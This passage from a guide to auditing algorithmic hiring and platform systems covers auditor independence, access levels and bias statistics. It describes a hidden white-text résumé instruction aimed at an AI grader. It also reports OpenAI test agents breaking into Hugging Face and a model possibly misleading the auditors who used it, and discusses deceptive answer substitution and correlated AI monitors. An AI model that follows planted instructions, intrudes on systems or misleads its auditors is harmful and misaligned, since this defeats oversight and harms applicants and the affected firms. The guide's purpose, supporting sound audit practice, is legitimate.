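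A smaller change would have prevented what happened at X. The platform could still choose its auditor, but for a fixed term of, say, three years, and it would need the regulator's consent to end the contract early. The auditor could then publish a critical report in the first year without losing the next two years' fees. It would still have a reason to be lenient in the third year, when the contract came up for renewal.

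### Grading the auditor, its technology and its evidence

These safeguards all concern people and money, so they don't help if the auditor uses software with the same faults as the system under audit, or relies on records that the auditee could have altered. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, September 2026) presents a protocol that grades independence in three parts. The protocol is designed for AI agents, which use tools and act with little supervision. Ghanem and Al-Bander consider a conventional audit sufficient for a model that only scores applications for a person to decide on, but even there the auditor may use AI to do the checking.

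| Grade | Auditor | Technology | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system or its operators review their own work | Same model, version, tools and hosting | The system's own account of what it did |
| 1 | Another team in the same organisation | Different version of the model, with shared tools or hosting | Logs that the system cannot alter but its provider can |
| 2 | An outside organisation paid by the auditee | Different model, vendor and tools | Signed logs in which later changes would show |
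| 3 | An outsider whom a third party appoints and pays | No shared AI model, for example fixed checks that anyone can repeat | Records from protected hardware, where invented entries would also show |

The overall grade is the lowest of the three. If a regulator appoints the auditor (3), but the auditor runs the auditee's own model (0) on the system's own record of events (0), the audit gets 0. The auditors in the X case would both get 2 in the first column. Guidehouse's review of Meta would probably get at most 1 for evidence, because Guidehouse worked from totals that Meta supplied.

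The technology column needs the most explanation. Suppose a hiring tool uses a language model to read résumés, and an applicant hides a line of white text instructing the model to award full marks. An auditor built on the same model reads the same line and may follow the instruction too, in which case it finds nothing wrong with the score. The tool might also favour résumés written in the model's own style. The auditor would have the same bias and also rate those résumés more highly.

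The effect is easy to calculate. Let *p* be the probability that the system gets a case wrong without noticing, and suppose the auditor also misses a fault with probability *p*. Let *ρ* be the correlation between their misses, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Then:

probability that both miss = *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*)

If *p* is 10% and the misses are unrelated, the system and the auditor both miss 1% of the time, so the auditor catches nine out of ten of the system's faults. If the correlation between their misses is 0.5, both miss 5.5% of the time, and the auditor catches fewer than half. If the correlation is 1, the auditor catches none.

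Adding more AI auditors helps less when their judgments are correlated. If *n* auditors have a pairwise correlation of *ρ*, they are equivalent to only *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a test in which nine AI judges from seven model families were equivalent to roughly two independent ones, which implies a correlation of about 0.44. With that correlation, even a thousand judges would be equivalent to fewer than three. Those judges were rating text, so the figure may not apply to auditing. Still, it suggests that using a different vendor reduces the problem without removing it. A person who recounts the applications, or a short program that applies fixed rules, shares none of the model's components but can still make the same mistake as the system, for instance by reading from the same incomplete file.

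Ghanem and Al-Bander add some rules that an auditor could adopt without the rest of the protocol. If either side won't disclose which model it uses, the technology grade cannot exceed 1. AI can gather evidence, but a named person signs the opinion. The auditor also states what each important record covers, since a log can be free of tampering and still be missing half the applicants.

The protocol's numbers are less trustworthy than its questions. Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate that an outside firm using the auditee's model family would find and report 8.9% of the hardest faults, while an internal team with unrelated technology and well-protected records would manage 51.6%. On those figures, the auditor's technology would matter more than its employer. But they assumed the inputs, including how often each kind of auditor reports what it finds, and they say the results describe their model,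 not any real system. Nobody has tested the protocol by planting faults in real agents.

Their calculation is also a reason not to use a single overall grade. The internal team gets only 1 because of its employer, yet in the model it does better than an audit that scores 2 in every column. Publishing all three grades and letting readers compare them makes more sense. The first column would still be crude, because an auditor bound by the Digital Services Act's rules and one working for a success fee both get a 2.

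### Questions to put to an audit report

A reader can often answer these questions from the report, the attached contract or the auditor's website. If not, the auditor should be willing to answer them.

- Who chose the auditor, and did anyone outside the auditee have to agree?
- Who paid, and could the result have changed the amount or the chance of being hired again?
- What else has the auditor sold to the auditee in the past year, and what is it free to sell next year?
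- How long has the auditor worked for this client? If it is new, what did the previous auditor find, and did the auditee fix it?
- Did anyone on the audit team recently work for the auditee, or go to work there afterwards?
- Who decided the scope and the criteria, and what does the contract exclude?
- On which points did the auditor give no conclusion, and why?
- Who could change the report or stop its publication?
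- Did the auditor use AI, and was it built on the same model as the system it was checking?
- Who could have altered or left out records before the auditor saw them?

A bad answer to one of these questions does not make the findings wrong. Pymetrics paid its auditors, for example, but they published their work, so others could check it. But if an auditor worked for a success fee and published no method, readers have no good reason to rely on a favourable result.

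## Getting the access and data the audit needs

Guidehouse, the reviewer in Meta's housing settlement, had only Meta's own totals to work from. An auditor's access limits what it can conclude, however independent it is. The auditor should negotiate that access before signing the contract, while it can still turn down the work.

### Kinds of access

| Access | What the auditor can establish | What stays open |
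|---|---|---|
| Published material | What the auditee claims, and whether its claims contradict each other | Whether the claims are true |
| Test accounts | What the system shows to invented users who differ in one respect | How it treats its real users |
| Queries, where the auditor chooses the inputs and sees the outputs | Whether changing one detail, such as a name, changes the decision | Failures on inputs that nobody thought to try |
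| Logs of past decisions | How often the system advanced real applicants from each group | Anything the log leaves out |
| Scores behind the decisions | How close people came to the cut-off, and what another cut-off would have done | Why the model gave those scores |
| Internals, such as the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) | Weaknesses that are hard to find from outside, and some of the reasons for an output | What people do with the output |
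| Training data | Whether the examples were unrepresentative or the labels skewed | What the model learned from them |
| Staff interviews | Why the auditee chose a target or cut-off, and how recruiters say they use the score | Whether these accounts are accurate |

An auditor given the access in a lower row does not automatically get the access in the rows above it. For example, an auditor who had every weight of a hiring model but no logs could not calculate the employer's impact ratio, because the ratio depends on who applied.

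*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four types of access. With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities behind an answer. White-box access lets the auditor examine the whole model and retrain it. Outside-the-box access covers the material around the model, such as source code, documentation, training data and the developer's own test results.

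Access doesn't help if the records don't exist. Verma and colleagues report that developers often regard documentation as slow and optional, and that poor logging makes systems harder to audit. It therefore makes sense for auditors to start by asking for a list of the records the auditee keeps, what each one contains and when the auditee will delete it.

### What extra access is worth

Auditors tend to ask for more access to the model, and companies tend to resist. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, investigated whether more data or computing power could make up for less access. They simulated the auditor with a "probe", a small neural network that learns to carry out one audit task. Their method has these steps:

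1. Choose what to audit, such as the gap in a model's treatment of two groups, and a measure of how well the probe does.
2. Build or collect cases for which the researchers already know the right answer.
3. Train the probe on some of these cases and test it on others.
4. Repeat this for every combination of three resources: how far into the model the probe can see, how many queries it can make, and how many parameters (adjustable numbers) it has, which stands for computing power.
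5. Draw a line through the combinations that give equally good results.

If deeper access reduces the number of queries an audit needs, the auditor can trade one for the other. But if deeper access doesn't change the result, the auditor gains nothing by pressing for it.

For the fairness task, the researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers on invented data, adjusting the training so that some treated two groups alike and others treated them very differently. The probe had to estimate each classifier's fairness gap, the difference between the two groups' average predictions. A tool that advances 40% of men and 30% of women has a gap of 0.10. At the shallowest level of access, the probe had only the classifier's predictions. Deeper levels added the raw score behind each prediction, then three hidden layers (the intermediate stages of the calculation), starting with the one nearest the output.

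The probe made between 4 and 100 queries for each estimate. With probes of 10,000 parameters or more, extra queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, while deeper access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. If the true gap is 0.10, the improvement from extra queries can determine whether an auditor notices the gap.

Goyal and colleagues explain that a fairness gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so the outputs already contain the information. The main problem is having too few of them. Suppose an auditor sends the hiring tool 50 test applications from men and 50 from women, and the tool's true selection rates are 40% and 30%. The standard error of the measured gap is then

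√(0.4 × 0.6/50 + 0.3 × 0.7/50) ≈ 0.095

which is almost as large as the gap itself. With 5,000 applications from each group, it falls to about 0.0095. An auditor who holds a copy of the model can run that many queries at will, but a vendor that wants to keep its model secret can offer the same benefit by raising its limit on queries.

### When the auditee may substitute answers

The manipulation task gave a very different result. In this task, the developer answers the auditor's query with the model's output for a different input. A vendor could hide a biased decision this way by reporting the tool's answer for a similar applicant who received a better decision. The researchers trained another 1,500 small classifiers. To make the substitutions hard to spot, they took each false answer from the closest input on which the model reached the opposite decision with about the same confidence.

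The measure of success was AUROC, the probability that the probe rates a randomly chosen substituted answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. A value of 0.50 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

With predictions alone, the probe stayed at about 0.50 regardless of its size or the number of queries. A bare "advance" or "reject" contains no information about the application that produced it. On average, access to the raw score added 0.08, and access to the last hidden layer added another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the first layer, which is closest to the input, added 0.05. With this additional access, more queries also helped, up to about 100 per model.

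These gains bring the average to only about 0.69, so even with all the layers, a typical probe would misjudge roughly three pairs in ten. Finding no sign of substitution this way is therefore weak evidence that the vendor was honest. The experiment also assumes that the developer hands over the real internals for the substituted input. A developer could try to fake those too, although Goyal and colleagues think this is harder than changing a single answer.

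The auditor can also catch a substitution by resubmitting past applications and comparing the new scores with the logged ones, or by asking for technical proof that the model under audit is the one in use.

A third task, lie detection, used four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Access to a single hidden layer brought most of the benefit. With full access and the most data, the probes averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on but only 0.67 on new kinds.

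The ranking of resources is more trustworthy than the exact figures. All three audits were simulations, and the classifiers in the first two tasks had only five inputs and fewer than 1,000 parameters each. To train the fairness probe, the researchers needed the true gap for 1,155 similar models, whereas an auditor of a hiring tool usually has one model and doesn't know its true gap. The charts also show the best of 64 runs for each combination, which makes the probe look better than it usually performs. However, a better method might need less access or data. The study did not test logs, documents or training data, which may matter more than hidden layers in many audits.

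### Is black-box access enough?

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that black-box access is the minimum an audit needs. Such access produces concrete evidence about the particular system, works for any kind of model and exposes less of the company's technology than deeper access does. They write that the results are "guaranteed to be faithful" to how the system would behave in practice. Cen's later study with Goyal and Ho shows that this guarantee fails if the audited company can substitute answers.

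Casper and colleagues argue more broadly against relying on queries. A system can receive far more inputs than anyone could test, so auditors have to guess which ones matter. Queries can expose failures but cannot prove that there are none. A developer that knows the test questions can also fix those answers without fixing the underlying fault. If a language model has a filter that blocks harmful answers, an auditor who sees only the final output cannot tell how the model would behave without it.

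An auditor with access to a model's internals can look for failures more directly. In a white-box attack, a program calculates which small changes to an input push the model most strongly towards a bad output, instead of trying changes at random. An auditor who can retrain the model can also check whether a few harmful examples undo its safety training.

Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might flatter its users' politics. An auditor who can only query the model can collect conversations and look for flattery. With access to the model's internals, an auditor can also test whether its internal values can be used to tell if the user is conservative or liberal. If they can't, that is much stronger evidence that the model does not adapt to the user's politics. If they can, that is weaker evidence that it does adapt, since a model may represent a fact about someone without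 using it.

The two positions conflict less than their titles suggest. Querying the system is enough when the criterion concerns rates or averages, the auditor can send enough representative inputs, and the auditee cannot recognise the test. Many bias audits of hiring tools could meet these conditions. Access to the system's internals becomes important when a single rare failure would do serious harm, or when the auditor has reason to doubt the answers.

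Auditors can answer some questions without querying the system or inspecting its internals. Researchers found the fault in the health-care algorithm by comparing its scores with patients' health. An auditor who had the model's weights but no health records would probably have missed it.

### Trade secrets and privacy

Companies resist giving auditors deep access mainly because it could expose trade secrets and personal data. This concern is reasonable, since a leaked model can't be recalled. But ordinary queries carry some risk too. Goyal and colleagues cite earlier work in which outsiders used queries to copy models' behaviour and extract training data. Any customer with an account poses that risk, so it is a poor reason to refuse an auditor. Casper and colleagues add that employees may be more likely than auditors to take know-how to a competitor, because AI companies regularly recruit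 from each other.

In 2021 Google told EU lawmakers that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than "direct access to source code". Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. The newer results partly support Google's claim when the auditor is measuring a fairness gap, but not when the auditor has to detect substituted answers.

Some tests are also hard to share securely. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most capable models, explains in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) that repeating a developer's test may require a near-identical version of the model, along with the original prompts and scoring rules. This may be infeasible if the test depends on confidential technology. An outsider can instead review the test's design from documents, but the Forum acknowledges that this cannot catch errors that appear only when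 someone runs the test.

Personal data raises a separate problem because the applicants, unlike the vendor, have no say in the contract. The auditor needs each applicant's sex and race to compare groups, but seldom needs a name or address. The employer can replace names with codes, though a job history may still identify someone in a small group.

Three arrangements deal with most of these objections.

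- In a secure room, the auditor works on the auditee's premises and takes away only notes and results. Casper and colleagues compare this to nuclear inspections, for which the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors. It gives the auditor flexible access, but travel costs money and the auditee can watch what interests the auditor.
- With supervised queries, the auditee's computer runs the auditor's analysis and returns the results. The auditor can develop the analysis on a mock model and invented data before submitting it for the real ones. This protects both weights and applicants, but the auditor has to verify that the program ran on the right model and the complete data. Some combinations of results would let the auditor reconstruct the model, so someone has to rule on disputed requests.
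- With confidentiality terms, the auditor sees secret material but promises not to reveal it. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive information to only part of the team, on site. The public then gets a redacted report, while the company's board and sometimes regulators get the full one.

Confidentiality terms should say what the auditor may publish as well as what it must keep secret. For the hiring tool, they could read:

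> The auditor will keep the model's weights, its source code and all records of identifiable applicants confidential. The auditor may publish its methods, its results, the access it received and every request that the vendor or employer refused. If the parties disagree about whether a passage is confidential, the arbitrator named in this contract will decide within ten working days. The published report will show where the auditor removed a passage.

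The right to list refused requests matters most. A reader who knows that the auditor saw only summaries can discount the conclusion accordingly.

### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI allowed three outside researchers to investigate, two from METR and one from Redwood Research working under contract to METR. The terms of the investigation appear in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

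The parties agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, what their reasoning was and whether they tried to conceal their actions. Six resembled questions METR had already proposed for such investigations. OpenAI asked for the other one and set the dates under review. The researchers agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation, its planned fixes or whether the incident was part of a wider pattern.

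They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers and read records of what the agents had done. They could request more data, but they could not search OpenAI's infrastructure themselves or query the main model involved. OpenAI said it had deactivated that model and closed it to its own researchers as well.

The original plan was for the researchers to spend two days on site. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts that it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the researchers pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in total, and gave them a broader set. They eventually had about 1,300 transcripts and substantially revised their report. If OpenAI had held them to two days, they would have had to rely on the narrower selection.

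Computing power also limited the work. The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the researchers used an OpenAI model for most of the analysis. They took no fee but used about $400,000 of free credits, and OpenAI raised their usage limit tenfold between the first visit and the last. That model had taken part in the incident, and METR could not rule out that it misled them.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report except the general scope and terms of the work. The researchers' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where noted in the report. Readers have to trust METR on this, but they at least know that OpenAI redacted material. METR also admits that its wish not to discourage other companies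 from inviting investigators affected some of its drafting and editing decisions.

Under these terms, the researchers got good evidence about what the agents did but almost none about whether OpenAI should have prevented it, because that question was out of scope.

### Researchers' access under Article 40

The METR team needed OpenAI's invitation to return. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal route to data from the largest platforms and search engines, which are those with more than 45 million users in the EU. According to Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, the European Commission added ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox to this group in August 2026. Article 40 does not cover hiring tools or benefits scores.

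Researchers ask platforms directly for public data. For non-public data, such as how a platform profiles users or flags content, they apply through a national regulator. If the regulator approves the application, it sends the platform a "reasoned request" on the researchers' behalf (Coimisiún na Meán, *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions*, 2025). The platform can ask for changes or go to mediation. Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish regulator, handles most requests because most of the platforms have their EU base in Ireland. The European Commission adopted the detailed rules for this procedure on 2 July 2025 (Seiling, Ohme and colleagues, *Time To Deliver*, 2025).

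*Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) summarises a talk in which Katrin Weller of the research institute GESIS set out the strict conditions for getting platform data. Applicants must belong to an academic institution and be free of commercial interests, which excludes an ordinary audit firm. They must study a systemic risk, show that they cannot get the data elsewhere, and have data protection plans that meet international security standards. Each platform requires a separate application.

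Platforms had lobbied against these rules, saying researchers could not be trusted with such sensitive data. Weller observed that the same platforms regularly sell such data.

So far the route has produced little. Regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). In mid-September, Bruns reported that they had not approved any. One team applied for TikTok data on 28 October 2025, the day the application portal opened. Two of its members had taken part in a pilot of the procedure. DSA Observatory's *If at first you don’t succeed* (2026) reports that the team was refused on 19 February, about 80 working days later. The application had failed five of the seven criteria. Among other things, the team had not sufficiently proved its independence from commercial interests or its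 ability to keep the data secure.

Some of this strictness protects users, and later applicants can learn from the refusals. Researchers also have to guess what data a platform holds, because the data catalogues platforms must publish are still superficial. Article 40 is not yet a dependable way for an auditor with a deadline to get data.

### An access request for three aims

An auditor who asks for everything gives the vendor an easy reason to refuse. The auditor of the hypothetical employer's hiring tool would do better to link each requested item to an aim of the audit, set a delivery date, and reserve the right to ask for more after a first look at the data.

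| Aim | Ask for | Leave out | If the auditee refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the rates at which the tool advances men and women | Every application from January to June 2026, with the applicant's sex, the score, the model version and the recruiter's decision, and with codes instead of names | Weights, source code and training data | Count the records in a secure room; if the employer refuses that too, give no opinion |
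| Check that the vendor answers test queries honestly | The exact score and hidden-layer values for each query, and permission to resubmit past applications and compare the scores with the logs | Training data | With the employer's consent, send test applications through the ordinary form without telling the vendor |
| Find out why the tool gives women lower scores | The definition of what the model predicts, its list of inputs, its training data in a secure room, supervised queries on its internals, and interviews with the engineers | A copy of the weights to take away | Report the gap, say that its cause is unknown, and list what the vendor withheld |

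## Measuring the system: a worked bias audit

An auditor who has the application records can compare men and women by counting and dividing. Local Law 144 requires little more. Interpreting the figures is harder when the groups are small, when many applicants have not stated their sex or race, or when the records come from another employer.

### What New York City's law requires

The calculations for the yearly audit appear in DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection:

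- If the tool picks applicants or sorts them into classes, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate.
- If the tool gives scores, the auditor finds the median score of the whole sample and calculates each group's scoring rate, the share of its applicants who score above that median.
- In both cases the auditor divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate to get the impact ratio.

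The auditor does this for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for the two combined. The categories come from the EEO-1, a form on which US employers report the make-up of their workforce to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the main federal agency that enforces laws against job discrimination. With two sexes and seven categories of race and ethnicity, one audit can contain 23 impact ratios.

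The published summary must give the number of applicants, the rate and the ratio for every category. It must also state where the data came from, when the employer began using the tool, and how many people the auditor left out because their sex or race was unknown.

These duties are a minimum. Under New York City's code (2021), a bias audit "shall include but not be limited to" a test for disparate impact, which occurs when a practice that looks neutral disadvantages one group. An auditor can therefore add margins of error and anything else that helps readers. The law has no pass mark, and DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a set of answers to common questions, confirms that the law requires no particular action whatever the results. Other laws against discrimination still apply.

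### The standing of the four-fifths rule

Readers tend to use the four-fifths rule as their pass mark. The rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978. It is not the legal test for discrimination, and the EEOC has called it "merely a rule of thumb", as Gerchick and colleagues point out.

In 2026 the federal government began to abandon the Guidelines. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded on 9 June that they adopt an unconstitutional reading of the Civil Rights Act. The federal personnel office dropped its references to them, effective 31 July, though NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations* describes the practical effect on private employers as limited. The EEOC has since sent the White House a proposal to withdraw them for review, according to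 Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Former leaders of the agencies disagree with the Justice Department, arguing in a response summarised in Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* that many years of Supreme Court decisions support disparate-impact claims.

New York City wrote the formula for the impact ratio into its own rule, so changes to the Guidelines would not affect the calculation. The audit's categories are less secure, because the city's code defines them by reference to the EEO-1 form. In July the EEOC (2026) proposed abolishing that form. *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (Hsu, 2026) reports that the commission voted 2–1 on 8 December to end the data collection. The city may therefore need to write its own list of categories.

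An auditor can still use 0.8 as a threshold, but should present it as a choice they made before seeing the data. Suggesting that a federal agency is likely to act on a ratio of 0.79 would be misleading.

### One ratio and its margin of error

Suppose a tool screened 400 men and 300 women last year. It advanced 120 of the men, a selection rate of 0.30, and 78 of the women, a rate of 0.26. The women's impact ratio is 0.26 / 0.30 = 0.87, which is above the 0.8 threshold. At the men's rate, 90 women would have advanced, 12 more than did. If the tool had rejected seven more women, the ratio would have fallen below the threshold, to 0.79.

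The ratio of 0.87 is exact for these 700 applicants. But the employer wants to know whether it can keep using the tool, and for that purpose last year's applicants are only a sample. A different 700 people would have given a somewhat different ratio.

Statisticians usually express this uncertainty as a 95% confidence interval. A ratio can fall from 1 only as far as 0 but can rise without limit, so they calculate the interval using the ratio's logarithm and then convert it back.

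1. The natural logarithm of 0.867 is −0.143.
2. The variance of the logarithm of a rate is roughly 1/(number advanced) − 1/(number who applied). The men and women are separate people, so the auditor adds the two variances and takes the square root to get the standard error: √(1/78 − 1/300 + 1/120 − 1/400) ≈ 0.124.
3. The interval on the log scale is −0.143 ± 1.96 × 0.124, or about −0.386 to 0.100.
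4. Converting back gives *e*<sup>−0.386</sup> ≈ 0.68 and *e*<sup>0.100</sup> ≈ 1.10.

The tool's underlying ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 0.68 to 1.10. That range includes 0.8, so the auditor cannot say whether the tool meets the four-fifths rule in the long run. It also includes 1, so the auditor cannot say that the tool disadvantages women.

If the two selection rates stayed the same, the auditor would need records of roughly 3,700 men and 2,800 women, about nine times as many as before, for the lower end of the interval to reach 0.8. The auditor would need even more if some people applied for several jobs, because the formula treats every application as independent evidence.

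Local Law 144 does not require a confidence interval, so a published summary can report 0.87 both for this tool and for one that has screened a million people. Only the applicant counts would show that the second figure is far more reliable.

### Applicants whose sex is unknown

Now suppose the tool also screened 150 people who did not state their sex, and advanced 30 of them. Under the city's rule, the auditor reports the number 150 and leaves these people out of the ratio. That does no harm if they resemble everyone else. The auditor can't check this directly, but can calculate how much including them might change the ratio.

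The ratio is lowest if all 30 who advanced were men and all 120 who did not were women. It is highest in the reverse case.

| Assumption about the 150 | Men advanced | Women advanced | Women's rate / men's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 120 of 400 (30.0%) | 78 of 300 (26.0%) | 0.87 |
| 30 men advanced, 120 women rejected | 150 of 430 (34.9%) | 78 of 420 (18.6%) | 0.53 |
| 30 women advanced, 120 men rejected | 120 of 520 (23.1%) | 108 of 330 (32.7%) | 1.42 |

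In the last row women do better than men, so under the city's definition the women's impact ratio would be 1 and the men's 0.71. If the auditor also accounts for sampling error by calculating an interval around each extreme, the full range runs from 0.42 to 1.77.

Gerchick and colleagues used a simpler bound for the published audits. For a group with *n* known applicants, of whom the tool selected *s*, and with *x* people missing from the data, they assumed that all *x* could belong to that group:

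*s*/(*n* + *x*) ≤ selection rate ≤ (*s* + *x*)/(*n* + *x*)

They then divided both ends by the most selected group's rate, which they left unchanged. For the women in the example, the lowest selection rate is 78/450 = 0.173 and the highest is 228/450 = 0.507. Dividing both by 0.30 gives a range of 0.58 to 1.69.

This range differs from the simpler method's range of 0.53 to 1.42 for two reasons. The simpler method ignores how many people of unknown sex advanced, so it allows for 150 extra successful women when only 30 people of unknown sex got through, which makes its upper end too high. It also holds the men's rate at 0.30, although some of the people of unknown sex may be men, so its lower end is not a true worst case. The researchers had good reason to use the simpler method, because the city doesn't require a summary to give the selection rate of people with missing data. An auditor who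 holds the records can calculate that rate and should use it.

The worst case is also very unlikely, since it requires every successful applicant in the missing group to be a man. A more useful figure is how many of them would have to be men to change the result. If the missing group has the same mix as the known applicants, it contains about 86 men and 64 women. If men and women in that group also had equal success rates, about 17 of the 30 who advanced would be men, and the overall ratio would be 0.89. The ratio drops below 0.8 only if at least 23 of the 30 were men.

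The missing group's selection rate is 20%, compared with 30% for men and 26% for women. If these applicants were otherwise like the rest, chance would produce a difference this large only about 4% of the time. Perhaps people who skip the question also write less detailed applications, or perhaps they expect discrimination. Either way, the auditor has a reason to look further. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that audits report this rate.

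### Why a rate above the median can mislead

The median has some practical merit as a cut-off for tools that give scores. An auditor can calculate it without knowing any employer's cut-off, and it usually leaves plenty of people on both sides. But few employers interview half of their applicants.

If two groups of 500 applicants each have 250 people above the median, both scoring rates are 0.50 and the impact ratio is 1.0. But suppose the employer has time to interview only the top 100 applicants, of whom 65 are from the first group and 35 from the second. The rates are then 0.13 and 0.07, and the ratio is 0.54. Its 95% interval runs from 0.36 to just under 0.80, so chance is a poor explanation for the gap.

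Gerchick and colleagues want auditors to measure disparities across the whole range of scores. Auditors would have to be careful at the top, where the number of people falls quickly. If the employer interviewed only ten people, seven from the first group and three from the second, the ratio would be 0.43 with an interval from about 0.11 to 1.65, which is so wide that it gives almost no information.

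Coarse scores cause another problem. If a tool rates people from 1 to 5 and the median is 4, the required calculation counts only those with a 5 as above the median, and they may be far fewer than half the sample.

### What 116 published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues collected 116 audits, of which 53% had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. When they looked separately at each set of results, such as the ratios by race for one tool, 23% of the sets had a ratio below 0.8. None of these low ratios came from a comparison by sex alone. In 41% of the sets with a low ratio, the rate for a group of non-white applicants was less than four-fifths of the rate for a group of white applicants, and the rest showed no clear pattern.

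An audit with many small groups will usually contain a low ratio even if the tool treats everyone alike, because the formula compares each group with whichever group happened to do best. The 53% is therefore not the share of tools that discriminate. If a tool advances 30% of every group in the long run and an audit covers 14 groups of 50 people, the best group's rate will typically be about 41% and the worst group's about 19% by luck alone, a ratio of 0.46. With 1,000 people in each group, the lowest ratio would typically be about 0.85. Comparisons by sex involve only two groups, usually large ones, so it isn't surprising that they produced no low ratios.

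But the 53% could also be too low because of missing data. About 83% of the audits lacked the sex or race of at least some applicants, and several lacked it for well over half of them. Using their simple bound, Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70% of the impact ratios could be below 0.8 in the worst case. The figure fell to 28% under the milder assumption that the missing people have the same mix of groups as the known ones. (In the worked example, this assumption narrows the range from 0.58–1.69 to 0.71–1.30.) The researchers doubted that the milder assumption holds in practice. Both percentages are the share of ratios that could be below 0.8 given the published figures, not estimates of how many tools fall short.

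Some audits reached firm conclusions from incomplete data. BABL AI, the firm behind *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, judged that the vendor Eightfold's matching tool had passed various audit standards, although demographic data were missing for the vast majority of applicants. The researchers found no published audit in which BABL AI had failed a tool on anything, but clients may not publish audits that report failures.

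Auditors also calculated impact ratios differently. By the city's definition an impact ratio can't exceed 1, yet 54% of the audits had at least one that did. Most of these were DCI Consulting's audits of HireVue tools, where the method of combining data sometimes produced a comparison group that didn't have the highest selection rate. Another auditor seems to have excluded small groups when choosing the comparison group. Using a comparison group with a lower selection rate raises the other groups' ratios, which can make disparities look smaller. For example, a group with a 36% selection rate has a ratio of 0.72 against a group at 50%, but 0.90 against a group at 40%.

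Two of the tools detected signs of cheating in coding tests, so being "selected" counted against a candidate. Suppose such a tool flags 4% of women and 2% of men. Applied mechanically, the formula gives women a ratio of 1.00 and men 0.50, which wrongly suggests that men are at a disadvantage. If the auditor instead counts the people the tool did not flag, the rates are 96% and 98%, and the women's ratio is 0.98. That ratio passes easily, even though the tool flags women twice as often as men. The auditor should report the two flag rates themselves and note that they are prone to error. Gerchick and colleagues sensibly left these tools out of their analysis of ratios.

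The city's example contains an error. One of DCWP's sample tables lists 408 Hispanic applicants and 204 selections, but in the table that combines race and sex, Hispanic men and women add up to 395 applicants and 172 selections. People of unknown sex can't explain the difference, because 13 extra applicants can't account for 32 extra selections. The first table gives an impact ratio of 0.97, while the second set of counts would give 0.84. These data are hypothetical, but the same check takes two minutes in a real audit, and the researchers found real audits whose selection rates did not match the counts printed beside them.

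### Very small groups

The city lets an auditor leave out the impact ratio for any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. The summary must still give that category's number of applicants and its rate, and must justify the exclusion.

A percentage is the wrong kind of limit. In the second of DCWP's examples, a tool scored 168 people, including four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men. Three of the four scored above the median, so their impact ratio is 1.00. If one of those three had not scored above the median, the ratio would have been 0.67. Four people are 2.4% of 168, so the exclusion does not apply and the auditor has to publish a ratio that means almost nothing. But in an audit of 100,000 people, the auditor could omit the ratio for a group of 1,900, which is easily enough for a reliable figure.

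Gerchick and colleagues report that, in practice, the exclusion often removed Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander applicants and American Indian or Alaska Native applicants from the published ratios. They add that 20% of the ratios in the reports examined for *Null Compliance* had missing information, again mainly for Indigenous groups. Even a few missing answers about race make the ratios for such small groups less reliable. If ten people are known members of a group and 40 applicants have not stated their race, the group's true ratio could be almost anything.

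An auditor can instead set the limit as a minimum number of people or a maximum interval width. For groups that do not meet the limit, the report would give the counts without drawing a conclusion. Merging small groups into "other" produces a steadier number but can hide opposite results among them. Adding a second year of records is better if the vendor has not changed the model in between.

### Other employers' data and made-up data

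Under the city's rule, an audit must normally use historical data, meaning records from the tool's actual use. These records can come from several employers, even if those employers were hiring for different kinds of jobs. An employer can rely on a pooled audit if it contributed its own records or has never used the tool.

Pooling data from several employers can hide one employer's result. Suppose the auditor combines the 700 applicants from the worked example with 10,000 from another employer, where half the applicants were men, half were women, and the tool advanced 40% of each group. The combined ratio is 1.00, and the first employer can publish that figure even though its own ratio was 0.87.

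Pooling data from different employers can also create a gap that does not exist at any one of them. In the next example, both employers treat men and women identically, but women mostly apply to the employer that rejects nearly everyone.

| | Men advanced | Women advanced | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| First employer | 400 of 800 (50%) | 100 of 200 (50%) | 1.00 |
| Second employer | 20 of 200 (10%) | 80 of 800 (10%) | 1.00 |
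| Both together | 420 of 1,000 (42%) | 180 of 1,000 (18%) | 0.43 |

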